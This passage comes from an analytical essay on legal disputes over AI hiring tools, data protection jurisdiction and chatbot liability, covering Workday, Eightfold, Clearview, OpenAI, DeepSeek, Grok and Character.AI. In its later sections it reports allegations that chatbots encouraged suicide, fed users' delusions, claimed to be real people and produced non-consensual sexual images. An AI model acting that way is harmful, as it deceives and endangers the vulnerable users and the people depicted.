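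Workday also argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law protects existing employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held. A court in Mobley's district had decided the opposite in 2017, but Workday argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined that decision, according to HR Dive. Success would have ended the collective's claim against Workday without settling whether a vendor can be an agent. The age claim survived. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the judge's order of March 6 as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

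In June 2026 Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that the law did not cover its screening of applicants outside California for jobs outside the state. Lin said the company could be liable for what it did at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Lawyers at Duane Morris pointed out that this was not a final ruling on the merits either. The case still appeared to be pending in early December 2026, and no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

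### Eightfold and the law on consumer reports

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another hiring software company, Eightfold AI, in California on January 20, 2026. They had applied for jobs through Eightfold's platform in 2025 and never got an interview, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*. They accused the company of compiling secret reports on them, in breach of the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and similar California laws, but did not allege discrimination.

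The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates consumer reporting agencies, which are businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them to others. Credit bureaus are the best known, but employers' background checks can also count as such reports. An employer must tell a job applicant about the report and get permission for it, and the applicant can dispute mistakes in it.

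The complaint closely follows the statute's wording, describing Eightfold's products as "AI-powered tools that assemble and evaluate information on prospective employees" (quoted in JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*). Eightfold allegedly gathers data from social media profiles and other online sources, then gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's likelihood of success. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human has read their applications. The plaintiffs want the court to declare these practices unlawful and prohibit them.

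Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company said it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the software analyses information applicants themselves have provided. On this account, the employer evaluates the applicant using Eightfold's software. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) supports that view, arguing that treating AI vendors as reporting agencies would stretch an old statute beyond its design, and that legislatures can write new rules if needed.

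Eightfold can also rely on *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), in which the federal appeals court that covers California held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, although it licensed software that lenders used to evaluate borrowers. But Fannie Mae buys loans, and its software told lenders which ones it would accept. Eightfold has no similar interest in whom its customers hire. Its business is evaluating candidates for other companies, which is closer to what a reporting agency does.

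Much may depend on where Eightfold's data come from. If the company only sorts the résumés an employer has received, it resembles the maker of a filing system. If it adds facts it collected elsewhere, it does much the same work as a background-check company, and applicants have the same need to see and correct the result.

In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that might have helped the plaintiffs. It said that employers had to follow the act when they used information gathered by third parties, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The statute did not change. The court had apparently not ruled on Eightfold's motion by early December 2026.

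Arguing that the software only informs employers, who then make the decisions, helps a vendor against Mobley's theory but is a poor defence to the claim against Eightfold, because the reporting law regulates the supply of information. That law covers credit bureaus even though they could argue that lenders make the final decisions.

### Where the argument still succeeds

Companies that leave the important decisions to someone else can still win this argument. In *Aslam*, Uber relied on an earlier case in which the UK Supreme Court had treated a hotel-booking website as only an agent. Lord Leggatt agreed with that result and explained how Uber's business differed from the website's.

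| | Uber | Typical hotel-booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price? | Uber | The hotel |
| What does the customer choose? | A standard ride with the nearest driver | A particular hotel |
| What are ratings for? | Managing and removing drivers | Helping customers choose |
| Can the supplier deal directly with the customer later? | No | Yes |
| Who collects the payment? | Uber | Usually the site |
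| Who writes the standard terms? | Uber | The site |

The last two rows are the same for both businesses, so collecting payments and writing the terms do not by themselves make a platform the provider. California's commission gave payment more weight when it rejected the PowerMeter comparison. In *Airbnb Ireland* (2019), the EU court applied the test it had used for Uber and ruled for the platform, classifying Airbnb as an information society service partly because hosts set their own rents.

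How a company charges can also matter. Amber Cars, a British minicab firm, set fares and made its drivers wear a uniform, but the drivers paid it a flat weekly fee and kept all the fares. In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that a driver could not sue the firm for race discrimination because it did not employ him. Leggatt doubted part of the court's reasoning but left open whether the result was right, because the firm earned nothing from individual trips.

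Courts also give contracts more weight under some laws than others. The hotel-booking case was about value added tax, and tax law generally lets businesses choose how to structure their transactions. The court could therefore start from the written agreements, whereas doing so in *Aslam* would have defeated the purpose of the employment statutes.

The reasoning in *Mobley* does not extend to vendors whose hiring software carries out an employer's own instructions. If an employer sets a program to remove applicants without a nursing licence, the employer has made the decision and has not delegated it to the vendor. The vendor's position is much weaker if its model determines the criteria for a good nurse and employers routinely follow its ranking. A contract clause saying that the customer makes all final decisions is unlikely to help if recruiters never see the applicants the software rejected.

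Vendors can respond by actually giving up control, for example by letting employers set the criteria and making it easy to review rejected candidates. That may help both applicants and the vendor's legal position, but it makes the product less attractive to employers who bought it to avoid reading thousands of applications.

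## Developers that say a country's law does not reach them

Workday argued that California law did not cover its screening of applicants in other states. Developers based abroad go further and deny that a country has any authority over them, though they may accept that its law covers the activity and that they carry it out. European data protection regulators have usually rejected this argument, with some support from the courts, but have had far less success in collecting fines.

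### How data protection law applies to companies abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. Britain kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. Under Article 3, the regulation applies to a company that does any of the following:

- handles personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the territory, wherever its servers are
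- offers goods or services to people in the territory, even free of charge
- monitors the behaviour of people in the territory, as far as that behaviour takes place there

Italy's highest court accepted in 2022 that a foreign company falls under the Italian regulator's authority if it has an establishment in the country, meaning a stable organisation through which it carries on real activity, even if minimal.

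Under the GDPR, whether a company "offers" a service to people in the EU depends on its intentions. According to the preamble, using a local language or currency may show that the company intends to serve them, but having a website they can open is not enough. These signs work better for online shops than for chatbots, which can answer in Italian even if the developer never planned to serve Italians.

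A foreign company covered only by the second or third test must normally appoint a representative in the EU. The EU AI Act also applies to some developers outside the EU.

### How an office can move a case

A company with no establishment in the EU can face the data protection authorities of every member state at once. Under the EU's "one-stop shop" for companies that have one, if a company's data handling substantially affects people in several member states, the authority in the country where it has its only or main establishment leads the case and consults the others. A company with its European headquarters in Dublin therefore deals mainly with the Irish authority.

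Another authority can still act if a matter affects people only in its own country, if the matter needs urgent provisional measures, or if the lead authority declines the case.

Opening an office in the EU makes it harder for a company to deny that the GDPR applies, and it can give regulators local assets to pursue. In return, the company faces one potential investigator instead of many, and it may be able to make this change after an investigation has begun.

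### Clearview AI and the meaning of monitoring

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites. Its software converts each face into a set of numbers and stores similar faces close together in a database of tens of billions of images. A client uploads a photograph and receives the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview sells this service for law enforcement and national security.

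Five European regulators have fined the company:

| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---:|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million (about €9 million) |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed its order, which brings the total to about €105 million.

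Clearview said it had "never had any contracts with any EU customer", according to IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. That is a good argument that it doesn't offer services in the EU, but it doesn't address whether the company monitors people there. The Greek authority accepted that Clearview offered no services in Greece and relied on monitoring instead, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

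Clearview appealed only in Britain, where it had no office but had given some organisations a free trial. Those organisations ran 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020. By the time the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview, the company's clients were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commissioner's decisions, ruled that he lacked jurisdiction. It agreed with him that Clearview's work was related to monitoring, because its clients used the results to monitor people. But those clients worked for foreign governments, whose activities European law does not regulate. 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers whose members represented both sides, summarises the ruling as placing Clearview's work inside the law's territorial scope but outside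 its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it covers.

The Commissioner appealed, and three judges reversed the decision on October 6, 2025, in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. They first considered the exclusion for activities "outside the scope of Union law". Clearview's lawyer, Anya Proops, argued that the exclusion applied to a private company whose work was closely connected to foreign states' police and security functions. Otherwise, she said, Europe would be regulating those states "by the back door".

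Proops had also compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges used the comparison against her. They held that the exclusion marks the division of powers between the EU and its member states, and that it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with people who never joined. Foreign states are outside the GDPR because of international law, which does not exempt Clearview because it is not a state.

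The judges then considered what counts as monitoring. Proops argued that someone has to examine or use the data, and that collecting and sorting it is not enough. The Commissioner's side gave the example of a hotel that leaves a security camera running in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring people even if nobody watches the recording, because it records them so that someone can watch later.

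The judges applied the same reasoning to Clearview's crawlers, the programs that search the web for faces. Before any client uploads a photograph, the database may link a person's face to pages that reveal their job, marriage or criminal record. Proops objected that Clearview sorts its data by face, not by behaviour. They replied that anyone who wants to monitor behaviour would organise the data by person.

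The judges also held, as a separate reason for their decision, that the GDPR covers data handling "related to" monitoring, so even if only the clients monitored people, Clearview's supply of the database would be connected closely enough to that monitoring. Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the case depended on the ordinary meaning of those words. She asked for a narrower reading because courts presume that statutes do not apply abroad. The judges rejected this because the GDPR expressly applies abroad.

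The ruling is persuasive on Clearview, but it does not mean that every company that copies web pages is monitoring people's behaviour. The judges accepted that merely gathering information about behaviour would probably not count as monitoring. A developer that collects text to train a language model does not normally organise it by person for later searches, so it would be harder for the Commissioner to win against that developer on this ground.

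The tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the grounds of appeal based on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the Commissioner. According to that account, Clearview must show that it does not monitor people itself, and also show either that its work is not related to its clients' monitoring or that the law exempts work for foreign states.

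More than four years after the Commissioner fined Clearview, the parties were still arguing over whether he had the power to do so. If Clearview loses that argument, the First-tier Tribunal still has to decide whether the company broke the rules and whether the fine was right.

### OpenAI and the Italian authority

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop handling the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there.

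On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI made certain changes. ChatGPT returned on April 28, less than a month after the order. OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data to train its models and given people in Europe, with or without an account, a form to object to that use. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

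The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine on December 20, 2024, in a decision dated November 2. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March fault to the regulator as a data breach, had started training without first identifying a legal basis, and had not told people enough about how it used their data. The Garante also objected to the lack of age checks and said OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign required in 2023. It ordered a new six-month campaign across Italian media.

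OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision on ten grounds. In one, it argued that the Garante had misapplied the test for offering services and had not explained why the GDPR covered the company from the day ChatGPT launched. The court in Rome did not rule on that argument. On March 18, 2026, it annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer the right authority to make it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

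OpenAI formed an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Garante's first order. The Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges. The Garante referred the breaches it considered ongoing to the Irish authority and kept those it considered finished.

The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. It says that if a company sets up its first EU establishment while a case is open, the case moves to the authority in that country unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had properly opened its case in January 2024 but did not decide it until November.

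The Garante answered that the opinion concerned continuing breaches. Colla pointed out that the board had written "mainly" about such breaches, which left room for others. She also thought the Garante's distinction was impractical, since a court would have to examine each breach in detail to tell which authority should have handled it. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

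Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the judge never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland cannot, a company could launch without an EU office, open one when regulators are close to a decision, and escape punishment anywhere in the EU for the launch. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

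Their concern is serious, but the gap is not yet certain. The board's opinion assumes that the new lead authority will continue a transferred case, and the Rome court did not rule that Ireland lacked the power. Colla acknowledged that the opinion is only guidance, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind courts in other countries. Even so, the judgment removed what Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind.

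OpenAI did not have to pay while the appeal was pending, but the court required it to provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT three years before the judgment to end the Garante's order, and the annulment of the fine did not undo those changes.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Within days in January 2025, millions of people downloaded a chatbot made by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. On January 28 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data DeepSeek collected. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

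On January 30, the Garante found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked, with some limits on new registrations, and existing users could still log in (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy and ordered the company to stop handling their data immediately. It also criticised DeepSeek for storing data in China, publishing its privacy policy only in English and failing to appoint an EU representative. The Garante imposed no fine, but disobeying the order could lead to fines and criminal penalties.

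DeepSeek had offered an app in Italian stores before removing it, and it was still serving registered users in Italy when it denied being in the market. Its argument would have been stronger if it had only ever run an English-language website that Italians happened to find. The Garante considered the matter beyond doubt and gave only a few lines of reasoning.

Dataconomy's *The first stone Italy blocks DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025) reported that some people who had already downloaded the app were still getting answers after the order, and that others might get around the block with a virtual private network, which can disguise a user's location.

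DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. In February 2025 it appointed a local representative and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, then had new downloads suspended from February 15, while existing users kept their access. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending that text to a Chinese cloud company and revised its privacy policy. The app returned to South Korean stores on April 28.

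Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to adequately protect the data it sent to China, stop sending it, or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did none of these. On June 27 Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to assess such reports. That procedure did not allow her to order the stores to remove the app, but both companies have large European businesses and cannot claim that EU law does not apply to them.

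Christakis and Monga note that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no EU establishment. Under the Rome court's reasoning, those authorities would have to hand over their cases if DeepSeek set up an establishment and had it recognised before they reached a decision.

### Collecting fines and blocking services

A regulator that wins a dispute over jurisdiction has established that its law applies, but it may still be unable to collect a fine. If the company does not pay voluntarily, the regulator must seize its assets or get help from another country's courts. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties, so a European regulator is unlikely to collect from a company whose property is all in the United States.

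Clearview had not paid "a single euro" of its fines by April 2025, according to an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* notes that the company had not contested most of them. In the decision model's terms, the penalty F is close to zero for a company that has nothing in the country and does not plan to move there, so raising the fine from €20 million to €200 million would make no difference.

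Proops used this problem in the British case, citing the principle that courts should not assume Parliament meant to regulate people abroad if doing so would be futile. The tribunal answered this well on the law, because the GDPR's wording leaves no doubt that it applies abroad, but the practical difficulty remains. Unpaid fines do have some effect, and CPO Magazine describes them as a growing barrier to opening a business in the EU. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview also told the British court that an order to delete data could end its business. However, it has ignored similar orders elsewhere.

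A regulator can block a service without finding the company's assets. The company loses users as soon as the block takes effect, and it can win them back by making changes. That gave OpenAI a reason to comply within a month in Italy and may help explain why DeepSeek complied in South Korea. However, both companies wanted to stay in those markets, and DeepSeek had begun cooperating with South Korea before its downloads stopped. In Italy, by contrast, DeepSeek initially said it could do without Italian customers.

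Removing an app mainly deters new users. People who have already installed it may keep using it, and a website can remain available, as DeepSeek's did. To go further, a regulator has to have internet providers block the service, which inconveniences users, though they can still get around the block with a virtual private network. A block can also take effect before any court has considered whether the law applies, so if the regulator is wrong, the public loses a lawful service in the meantime.

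For chatbots, the evidence from these few cases favours blocking over a fine that the regulator cannot collect. Blocking would have almost no effect on Clearview, because it has no European customers. Its crawlers collect photographs of Europeans from outside the continent, and police in Brazil could still search for those people if every European internet provider blocked Clearview's website.

In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law could make executives personally liable for GDPR violations, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*. However, a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and managers with no plans to visit Europe might ignore this threat too.

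## Chatbots under online safety and product liability law

Data protection law applies to chatbots fairly easily because it covers almost anyone who handles personal data. Online safety and product liability laws are narrower. Legislators wrote online safety rules mainly for platforms where people see each other's posts, but a chatbot can produce something harmful that only one person sees. Judges developed product liability around physical goods such as cars and water heaters, whereas a chatbot produces text.

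In Britain, because of this mismatch, the Online Safety Act did not cover part of a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In the United States, chatbot developers have argued that liability law does not cover the text their products generate. A federal judge in Florida let most of one such case proceed in 2025, but the parties settled before trial.

### What the Online Safety Act covers

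The Online Safety Act 2023 broadly regulates user-to-user services, where people can encounter what other users post, as well as search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces it. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot is entirely outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
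- It does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

Even if a chatbot fails one of these conditions, the Act covers only some of what it produces. The duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share with each other or encounter through search results. A separate part of the Act requires age checks for pornography. The Act therefore treats an AI-generated image differently depending on how the user obtains it and who else can see it.

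| Situation | Does the Act cover the image? |
|---|---|
| A user has Grok make an image on X and shares it there | Yes, as user-generated content |
| A chatbot shows an image it found by searching the web | Yes, as search content |
| A user privately generates a pornographic image | Yes, but the duty is to keep children out |
| A user privately generates any other image without a web search | Generally no |

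These boundaries suit a law about how platforms spread content, but they do little for the person depicted when someone makes a degrading image in a private app and then emails it to others. Criminal law did apply to the user. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already illegal, and from February 6, 2026, so was creating or requesting one. But Ofcom had no power under the illegal content duties to act against a company whose standalone chatbot made the image.

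### The Grok investigation

In early January 2026, reports spread that people were using the Grok account on X, Musk's social network, to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 15, Ofcom noted that X said it had taken steps to stop the account from creating intimate images of people.

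X had little room to deny that the Act applied. It is a user-to-user service, and AI-generated content that users share on such a service counts as user-generated, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, which provides Grok as a separate service. On February 3 it announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service, but was still examining whether the pornography rules required xAI to check users' ages. Ofcom was already using those rules against another AI company, Novi, over its Joi.com service.

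Ofcom publicly announced the limit on the Online Safety Act's coverage itself, whereas in most coverage disputes a company denies that a rule applies and the regulator insists that it does. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, remarked that it takes "more than a superficial understanding" of the Act to see why Ofcom investigated X but not xAI. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already acknowledged that the Act did not cover all chatbots. The government later sought powers to close the gap.

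Ofcom's caution was reasonable, because a fine based on a strained reading of the Act could have been overturned on appeal. But other developers of standalone chatbots can now cite Ofcom's statement if they are accused of breaching the same duties.

The Information Commissioner opened a data protection investigation into both X and xAI on February 3, looking partly at whether Grok had adequate safeguards against making harmful images from personal data. Data protection law does not require a second user to see the image, so it can also apply to the standalone app.

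Ofcom's own inquiry has moved slowly. Its researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March using accounts that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without a verified adult age could still open age-restricted pornography on X under specific conditions, which were not directly related to the reports about Grok. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children on October 14, without deciding whether X had broken the law.

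The remaining case concerns illegal content and X's systems for handling complaints. By October 14, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X, though it promised another update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom has not itself announced such a finding.

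If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to block a service. However, Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom can start that process only while a breach continues (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). X could therefore avoid a block by fixing the problem before Ofcom starts the process, although Ofcom could still fine it for the breach.

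### The three defences in American courts

People who blame an American chatbot for a death or injury have mostly relied on general liability law. Under strict product liability, they must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. They can also sue for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, or under consumer protection laws that prohibit deceptive and unfair business practices. Developers have three main defences.

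The First Amendment generally prevents courts from awarding damages for protected speech. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, argued that this rule covers its chatbots' output. It said courts had consistently used the rule to dismiss negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, even where the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that users have a right to receive the output, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

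Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory comment. The protection may not cover a chatbot's answers, because the developer's own system composes them and the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as its provider.

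A developer can reply that the real sources of a chatbot's output are the user's prompts and other people's writing in the training data. That reply is plausible when the chatbot repeats a web page word for word, but much weaker when it writes a new message to a particular user. In Britain, a private chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act's main duties because no other user supplied its output, and the same fact weakens a Section 230 defence in the United States.

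Section 230 may not protect even an ordinary platform against complaints about its design. In February 2026, California judge Beth McGowen tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok had built addictive features that harm children. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that TikTok had relied on Section 230.

Developers argue that strict product liability doesn't cover chatbots because a chatbot is a service, or a collection of ideas and words, rather than a product. In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

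Only the product argument is strictly a coverage dispute, since it depends on what "product" means. The speech defence holds that the Constitution forbids courts from applying the law to chatbot output, whatever the law's wording, and Section 230 is an immunity that overrides state law. The product argument also gives the developer less protection. If a judge decides that a chatbot is a service, the plaintiff loses the strict liability claim but can still try to prove negligence or deception. The speech defence could end all of these claims if the court accepts it in full.

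### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that her son had become addicted to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters and had exchanged romantic and sexual messages with them.

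According to Garcia, Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a language model at Google and wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired both men. If this account is accurate, the founders knew about Google's safety objections when they launched Character.AI.

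On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Like the judge in the Workday case, Conway had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death or was badly designed.

On speech, Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling to young men. But the company also had to show that the chatbots' output was speech, and at this stage of the case she was "not prepared" to decide that it was.

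The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, since courts protect expression in both settings. Conway answered that they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. In her view, speech has to express something. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they let a language model decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them.

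The free-speech group FIRE objects in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway gave the issue "only a cursory analysis". The objection has some force. If users have a right to receive information, it is not obvious why that right should depend on whether a person made each expressive choice. Developers also shape a chatbot's output through training and instructions, which could count as expression. But Conway left open whether the Constitution protects chatbot output until later in the case, when the parties would have evidence about how the system worked.

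Conway's answer on the product defence was more definite. Courts usually refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books for this reason. They disagree about social media. A California state court thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court found that some features of social media platforms were comparable to physical goods. Conway also relied on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim was about its design and not about any idea it conveyed.

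Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, holding that it was a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let users report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its chatbots human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

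This distinction between design and expression is clear for age checks, which a company can add without changing any messages. It is less clear for human mannerisms, because a chatbot displays them through its words. Garcia could argue that the company had programmed this behaviour into every conversation, while the company could argue that she was objecting to expression. At trial she would also have had to prove that the design caused the death.

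Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Other companies have similarly argued that someone else is the regulated party. Conway let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied technology for the underlying model and specialised computing services that the app could not have run without. If true, that could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. Garcia had also adequately alleged that Google knew of the dangers and substantially helped the app's maker.

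Conway found that, on the facts alleged, Character Technologies owed users a duty of care because it had released a product with a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She also allowed a claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, based on allegations that chatbots insisted they were real people, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants had relied mainly on the speech and product arguments, and neither of her rulings on those arguments depended on Section 230.

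Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on January 7, 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar lawsuits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

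Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. FIRE notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Other judges may find Conway's ruling persuasive, but it does not bind them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". He also thought such suits might "extinguish the AI industry". The settlement supports neither prediction, since companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid a public trial about a child's death.

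### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The largest group of chatbot cases is in San Francisco. State judge Stephen Murphy agreed in early 2026 to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order appears in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). That title is an administrative label and does not mean a judge has classified ChatGPT as a product.

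Lawyers described eight of the cases in the request for coordination. Five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it violated a statute, so they will have to show that the statute applies to a chatbot. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By early December the court did not appear to have ruled on any of the three defences in the coordinated cases.

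Courts have ruled against OpenAI in other decisions, but none settles whether product liability law covers ChatGPT. In one federal case, the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the suit because of parallel cases in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused on April 13, 2026. He also declined to pause the case, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

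On the same day, California state judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until May 6. His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes the order as temporary, pending a hearing on a longer injunction. A court can evidently control access to a chatbot in an emergency before anyone has settled how liability law classifies it.

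OpenAI has also made arguments that do not depend on the nature of software. In September 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

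Conway's ruling helps the plaintiff somewhat, because it recognised a duty under Florida law where a developer had allegedly created a foreseeable risk. But the ruling concerned harm to a user, and a user's crime against strangers is harder to foresee. A court could accept OpenAI's argument even if it treats ChatGPT as a product.

### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument about products by suing under consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the statute Garcia had used. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly. It also alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. No court has yet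 tested these allegations.

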